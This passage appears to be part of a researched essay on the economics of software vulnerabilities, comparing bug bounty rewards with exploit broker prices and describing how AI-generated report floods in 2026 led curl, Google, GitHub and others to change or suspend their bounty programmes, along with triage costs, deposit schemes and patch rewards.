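In a bounty programme, a researcher reports a flaw privately, and the software maker decides whether it is real and how severe it is, then pays a reward based on a price list. Many programmes run on platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which handle reports and payments. The researcher usually keeps quiet until the fix is out. An exploit broker needs the researcher to keep quiet for much longer, because its customers want to break into phones and computers for as long as they can.

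Price lists are easiest to compare for phones and browsers, where both kinds of buyer want a "chain", several flaws combined into one complete attack. The most expensive chains are "zero-click", meaning the victim doesn't have to do anything. The table uses figures from Apple, SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* and, for the brokers Zerodium and Crowdfense, SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $2 Million for iOS Hacks* and SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*.

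| Target | Maker's top reward | Brokers' top advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Apple, October 2025: $2 million for a zero-click chain, before bonuses (previously $1 million) | Zerodium, 2019: $2 million; Crowdfense, 2024: $7 million |
| Android phone | Google, spring 2026: $1.5 million for a zero-click attack on the security chip in its Pixel phones (previously $1 million) | Crowdfense, 2024: $5 million |
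| Chrome browser | Google, spring 2026: $250,000 for a full chain | Crowdfense, 2024: $3 million |

Crowdfense advertised prices more than three times as high as the makers' for phones and 12 times as high for Chrome. Part of the difference is the price of secrecy. *What Is a Bug Worth?* argues that a broker's price, unlike a bounty, also reflects exclusive use and the seller's obligations. The essay distinguishes between a flaw, a tested way of using it, a full chain of exploits, and access to somebody's data. Access can be much cheaper than a chain. According to a US indictment in March 2025, the Chinese hacking contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it broke into.

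If a messaging app used the photo library to display pictures from strangers, the missing length check might become the first link in a zero-click chain. That would not make the flaw worth millions, because somebody would still have to find the other links and make them work together reliably, and most flaws never become part of a chain.

Advertised prices are also maximums, and nobody has to pay them. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) ranks the evidence for well-known prices and treats brokers' price lists as offers, not evidence of payment, including the $20 million advertised by the broker Operation Zero. One of the better-supported payments it lists is the $900,000 that the security firm Azimuth received for opening the iPhone of an attacker in San Bernardino, California, according to a 2021 Washington Post report. The two figures concern different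 phones, years and kinds of access, so comparing them doesn't show how far sales fall below offers.

### How bounties changed in 2026

curl had run a bounty since April 2019. It led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost over $100,000 in rewards, and its lead maintainer was proud of it. He closed it on 31 January 2026, in what Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, calls "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". He told The Stack that bounties had been good for open source but that the number of poor reports was putting them at risk.

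Other programmes followed:

| Date in 2026 | Programme | Change |
|---|---|---|
| March | Google's open-source bounty | Demanded stronger proof for some projects, such as a reproduction in its fuzzing service or a patch that maintainers had merged |
| By spring | Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that several software companies pay into | Paused new submissions |
| April | Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software | Paused its bounty |
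| Spring | Google's Chrome bounty | Cut the base reward for memory flaws to $500 |
| 27 July | GitHub | Moved its highest rewards to an invitation-only group |
| 1 October | Google's open-source bounty | Stopped taking reports of flaws in its products |

Google introduced stricter rules for bug reports in March (CSO Online, 2026, *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google*), but they evidently weren't enough. By October it was complaining of "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid", and it suspended its open-source bug bounty (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Rewards had ranged from $100 to $31,337. Google still accepts reports about attacks on its software supply chain, and it promises news of a redesigned programme in early 2027. The suspension covers projects as widely used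 as the Go programming language (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

The Internet Bug Bounty's pause also ended rewards at projects that depended on it. Node.js, which had no bounty budget of its own, stopped paying for reports but still accepts them.

Under its new price list, GitHub pays more to researchers with a record of good reports. A critical flaw earns $10,000 in the public programme and at least $30,000 in the private one, and a low-severity flaw earns $250 in the public programme against $1,000 in the private one. Researchers qualify for the private programme with one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low. GitHub (2026) also limits newcomers on the public programme to four reports until they have a good enough score on HackerOne. A newcomer with one real finding can still report it, but the limit won't stop someone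 who opens many accounts.

Google paid a record $17.1 million in bounties in 2025 and expects its total to rise in 2026, even though many individual rewards are smaller, according to its announcement in Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. By March 2026, outsiders had reported more Chrome bugs than in all of 2025, and Google now steers them towards bugs that its own tools are less likely to find, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). The Chrome cuts and the higher Android maximum fit a policy of paying less for bugs that a model can find and more for those that still take an expert.

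### Did curl's decision work?

Curl's maintainer writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) that low-quality AI reports were no longer a problem after curl returned to HackerOne in March, this time without rewards. Reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the share that proved to be vulnerabilities went back up to 15 or 16%, and nearly all the reports showed signs of AI help.

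Better AI models could explain the improvement even if curl's decision had no effect. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list changed from slop to mostly correct at about the same time, though the kernel developers had not closed a bounty. But programmes that still paid kept receiving junk. Bugcrowd's submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false alarms or poor AI work, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Google's open-source bounty had the same problem in October. Most likely, better models improved the reports of skilled people, and the absence of money kept away many unskilled ones. This is only a comparison between a few very different projects, though.

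Removing the reward did not reduce curl's workload. In one April week curl received seven reports, one of which was a vulnerability, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*. People now report flaws for reputation, for research or because a model makes it easy, and a project can't remove those motives by ending its payments.

### What it costs to judge the reports

Bug bounties worked when finding a flaw took the most effort. A researcher spent days on a report, so few people sent one without good reason. With AI, sending a report takes almost no effort, but the recipient still has to read every one.

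curl published enough figures for a rough calculation. In its first five and a half years, according to Stenberg, in *curl bug-bounty stats*, the bounty drew 477 reports, of which 73 were vulnerabilities, and the average reward was $1,220. In July 2025 Stenberg wrote that each report took up three or four people, perhaps for 30 minutes each and sometimes for up to three hours. At the low end, that is 1.75 hours of work per report, or $175 if an engineer costs $100 an hour. Google's open-source bounty makes a useful comparison. In 2025 it received 192 reports and rewarded 62, for just under $330,000 in total, according to heise online's *Google*. The table assumes that Google's engineers needed as long per report as curl's.

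| | curl, 2019–2024 | Google open source, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports for each one accepted | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Average reward | $1,220 | About $5,300 |
| Cost of judging, per accepted report | About $1,140 | About $540 |

So the time curl's volunteers spent was worth nearly as much as the researcher's reward. The estimate could be too high, because Stenberg says the worst reports took only a few minutes to dismiss. It could also be too low, because long, plausible reports took far more than half an hour. For Google, judging cost about a tenth of the reward, and the bounty was a bargain.

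Judging quickly becomes a larger part of the cost as the share of valid reports falls. If one report in 30 were valid, Google would spend about as much on judging as on the reward. If the share were lower, most of the programme's cost would come from reading invalid reports. A "vast majority" of invalid reports could easily mean a share that low.

Companies can pay a bounty platform to judge the reports they receive. YesWeHack's *Pricing* (2025) lists the French platform's rates for British public bodies. Licences start at £27,000 a year, which covers judging up to 100 reports, and rise to £95,000 for 1,000 and £380,000 for 5,000. From one tier to the next, each extra report costs between £55 and £92. At curl's rate of 6.5 reports per vulnerability, finding one real flaw would cost roughly £360 to £600, more than the platform's typical reward of £50 to £250 for a low-severity flaw. The price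 list has no item for checking the eventual fix.

Someone who spends $1 on an AI-written report with a 1% chance of a $500 reward gains $4 on average. At $175 per report, the project spends $17,500 judging the 100 reports sent, on average, for each reward. An ordinary bounty gives the sender no reason to consider that cost.

Duplicate reports add to the work. A programme normally pays only the first person to report a flaw, but somebody has to read the later reports to recognise them as repeats. Anthropic's ledger shows that even one careful sender produces many duplicates, and a crowd using similar models on the same code will produce more.

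### Charging people to report

One answer is to make reporters risk some money. Cantina, a bounty platform for blockchain software, lets programmes require a deposit, for example $100. Reporters get it back if the report is valid or an honest mistake, and lose it for spam, careless AI work or a greatly inflated severity rating. Anyone who passed on a model's severity ratings without checking them would risk losing the deposit, since Claude often rates flaws higher than maintainers do.

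Refunding deposits for honest mistakes is essential. With a $500 reward and a 15% chance of being right, roughly curl's long-run average, a reporter expects to earn $75 per report. If reporters lost a $100 deposit for every wrong report, the expected loss would be $85, so even a typical honest researcher would stop reporting. But someone has to read a report to decide whether a mistake was honest, so the deposit can save reading work only by discouraging people from sending spam.

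Ethereum's bug bounty for its blockchain software takes a simpler approach. Before the form accepts a report, the reporter must make a small, nonrefundable payment that destroys some of the network's currency. The form also requires a working proof of concept. Ethereum can charge this fee without judging anyone's honesty, but reporters who are right have to pay it too.

Bram Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, argues in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that people should pay a deposit when they submit a report. He also sees a risk that dishonest programmes will collect the money and reject everything. A reader's comment under the post suggests giving forfeited deposits to charity to remove that temptation. The same reader had taken part in a contest where judges went through hundreds of reports to find a few valid issues, and warns that requiring a proof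 of concept helps less than one might hope, because chatbots write bad ones too.

Deposits could cut the number of worthless reports, but they don't help with curl's present problem, which is that most reports describe something real that needs fixing.

### What exploit prices can say about security

Crowdfense's top offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, when it was for a zero-click attack by text message, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. The rise could be good news, because the price of an attack should go up when it takes more flaws and more skill. SecurityWeek explains that stronger defences mean a single flaw is rarely enough to take over a modern phone, which is why Operation Zero asks for whole chains of flaws.

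ForkLog, a mainly cryptocurrency news site, gives two other reasons. New buyers such as Dubai-based Crowdfense had much more money than Zerodium, whose top price was about $2.5 million. Apple and Google also began updating their software faster, which shortened an exploit's useful life and made the business riskier for brokers. More money among buyers would raise prices even if phones were no harder to attack. A shorter life should lower what buyers will pay for each exploit, but it also raises demand because they need replacements more often.

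A fall in prices would be just as ambiguous. Prices might drop because AI had flooded the market with working attacks, which would be bad for everyone else, or because software makers were finding and fixing the same flaws so quickly that a secret attack was no longer worth much.

Published price lists show no such fall so far. ForkLog's article, published after Crowdfense's 2024 announcement, still gives $7 million for iPhone exploits and $5 million for Android. This is weak evidence about the effect of AI, because a broker can buy less without changing its list. The lists also cover the hardest targets, where easier discovery would probably affect prices last, and nobody advertises a price for an attack on a small photo library.

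How long a flaw stays secret depends on how often someone else finds it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the US research organisation RAND studied more than 200 exploits in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). They estimated that outsiders would find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile's flaws within a year, and that an exploit lasted nearly seven years on average. At 5.7% a year, about three quarters of a stockpile would still be secret after five years. If outsiders found half of the flaws each year, only about 3% would still be secret by then.

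RAND's 2017 rediscovery rate, which works out at about 0.016% a day, also bears on how long maintainers can safely spend checking a fix in private. The break-even rate in the earlier rough calculation was 0.7% a day, more than 40 times higher. By RAND's figures, then, the risk of rediscovery alone would not have been a reason to rush the check.

Those figures describe attacks that skilled people found and kept before AI models could search code. In 2026 the kernel developers and PHP's security team both received reports of the same flaw from several finders within days or weeks. These cases stood out because of the coincidence, so they can't supply a new yearly rate, but they do make the old one a poor guide for flaws that current models can find. If such flaws now stay secret for only weeks, brokers will pay little for them and spend more of their money on the exploit chains that models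 can't yet build.

Exploit brokers and their customers benefit from bad fixes. When an incomplete fix breaks an exploit, its owner may be able to replace it with little work, as in some of the 2020 attacks that Stone reviewed. A thorough fix forces the owner to start again.

### Schemes that pay for repair

The Internet Bug Bounty, which has awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, spent 80% of its money on discoveries and 20% on repair before it paused payouts. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that HackerOne, which runs the program, said AI was changing the balance between findings and the capacity to repair them. For curl, the 20% went to the project. At that split, a researcher's average reward of $1,220 would have brought curl about $305, or three hours of an engineer's time. The project received its share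 for every rewarded flaw, regardless of how well it made the repair.

Google has paused its open-source bounty and now directs researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for improvements to other people's open-source projects as well as its own. Under the 2025 terms in Google's *Patch Rewards Program Rules*, rewards ran from $100 to $15,000. A patch qualified only after the project's maintainers had accepted it and left it in place for a month, and Google could give the maintainers part of the reward if the patch had taken them a lot of work.

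A month is too short to expose most bad fixes, judging by how long those in Li and Paxson's sample lasted. The rule's test is also whether maintainers have withdrawn the patch, but the usual response to an incomplete fix is to add a second patch, which would not obviously disqualify the first. Acceptance by the maintainers doesn't guarantee an independent review either, because core developers can claim rewards for patches to their own projects.

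The programme is better at choosing which fixes to reward than at checking that they work. Google considers patches for a single flaw only case by case, and pays most for changes that prevent a whole class of mistake. For the photo library, adding one length check would probably earn a few hundred dollars at best. Replacing the code that reads photo files with an equivalent in Rust, which prevents most memory errors, could have earned up to $15,000, or up to $45,000 in 2025 if Google had counted the library as core infrastructure. The replacement would also remove the flawed routine that handles the photographer's name, which a patch to the caption code would leave in place.

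Google's Android bounty now strongly encourages researchers to attach a proposed patch to most reports. That helps if the researcher understands the code. But AI has made patches easy to produce too, and Google writes that many AI-generated patches take maintainers more effort to sort and review than they are worth. Paying extra for any attached patch could therefore overload patch review with low-value submissions, as rewards did with triage.

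Contests can set stricter conditions because the organisers know the flaws in advance. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge scored patches with automatic checks, but some incorrect patches still passed. Contests such as Pwn2Own, whose Irish event paid out $1.2 million in 2026, reward successful attacks and leave the fix to the product's maker.

Ordinary bounties do pay for one kind of independent check after a fix is released. Stenberg noticed that some of curl's best security researchers studied earlier fixes for gaps, and a gap that turned out to be a vulnerability earned a reward like any other. Google similarly offers a bonus of up to $250,000 for getting around a defence rather than a patch: MiraclePtr, which protects Chrome against certain memory errors. A software maker could offer a similar bonus for every important fix. But researchers can study the fix only once it is public, when attackers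 can study it too.

GitHub's private group shows a way around that. A maker could show a draft fix to a few researchers it already trusts and pay them to attack it before release. It would have to pay them for their time, as companies pay penetration testers, because a reward for each gap would give nothing to a researcher who spent two days on a sound fix and found no gaps.
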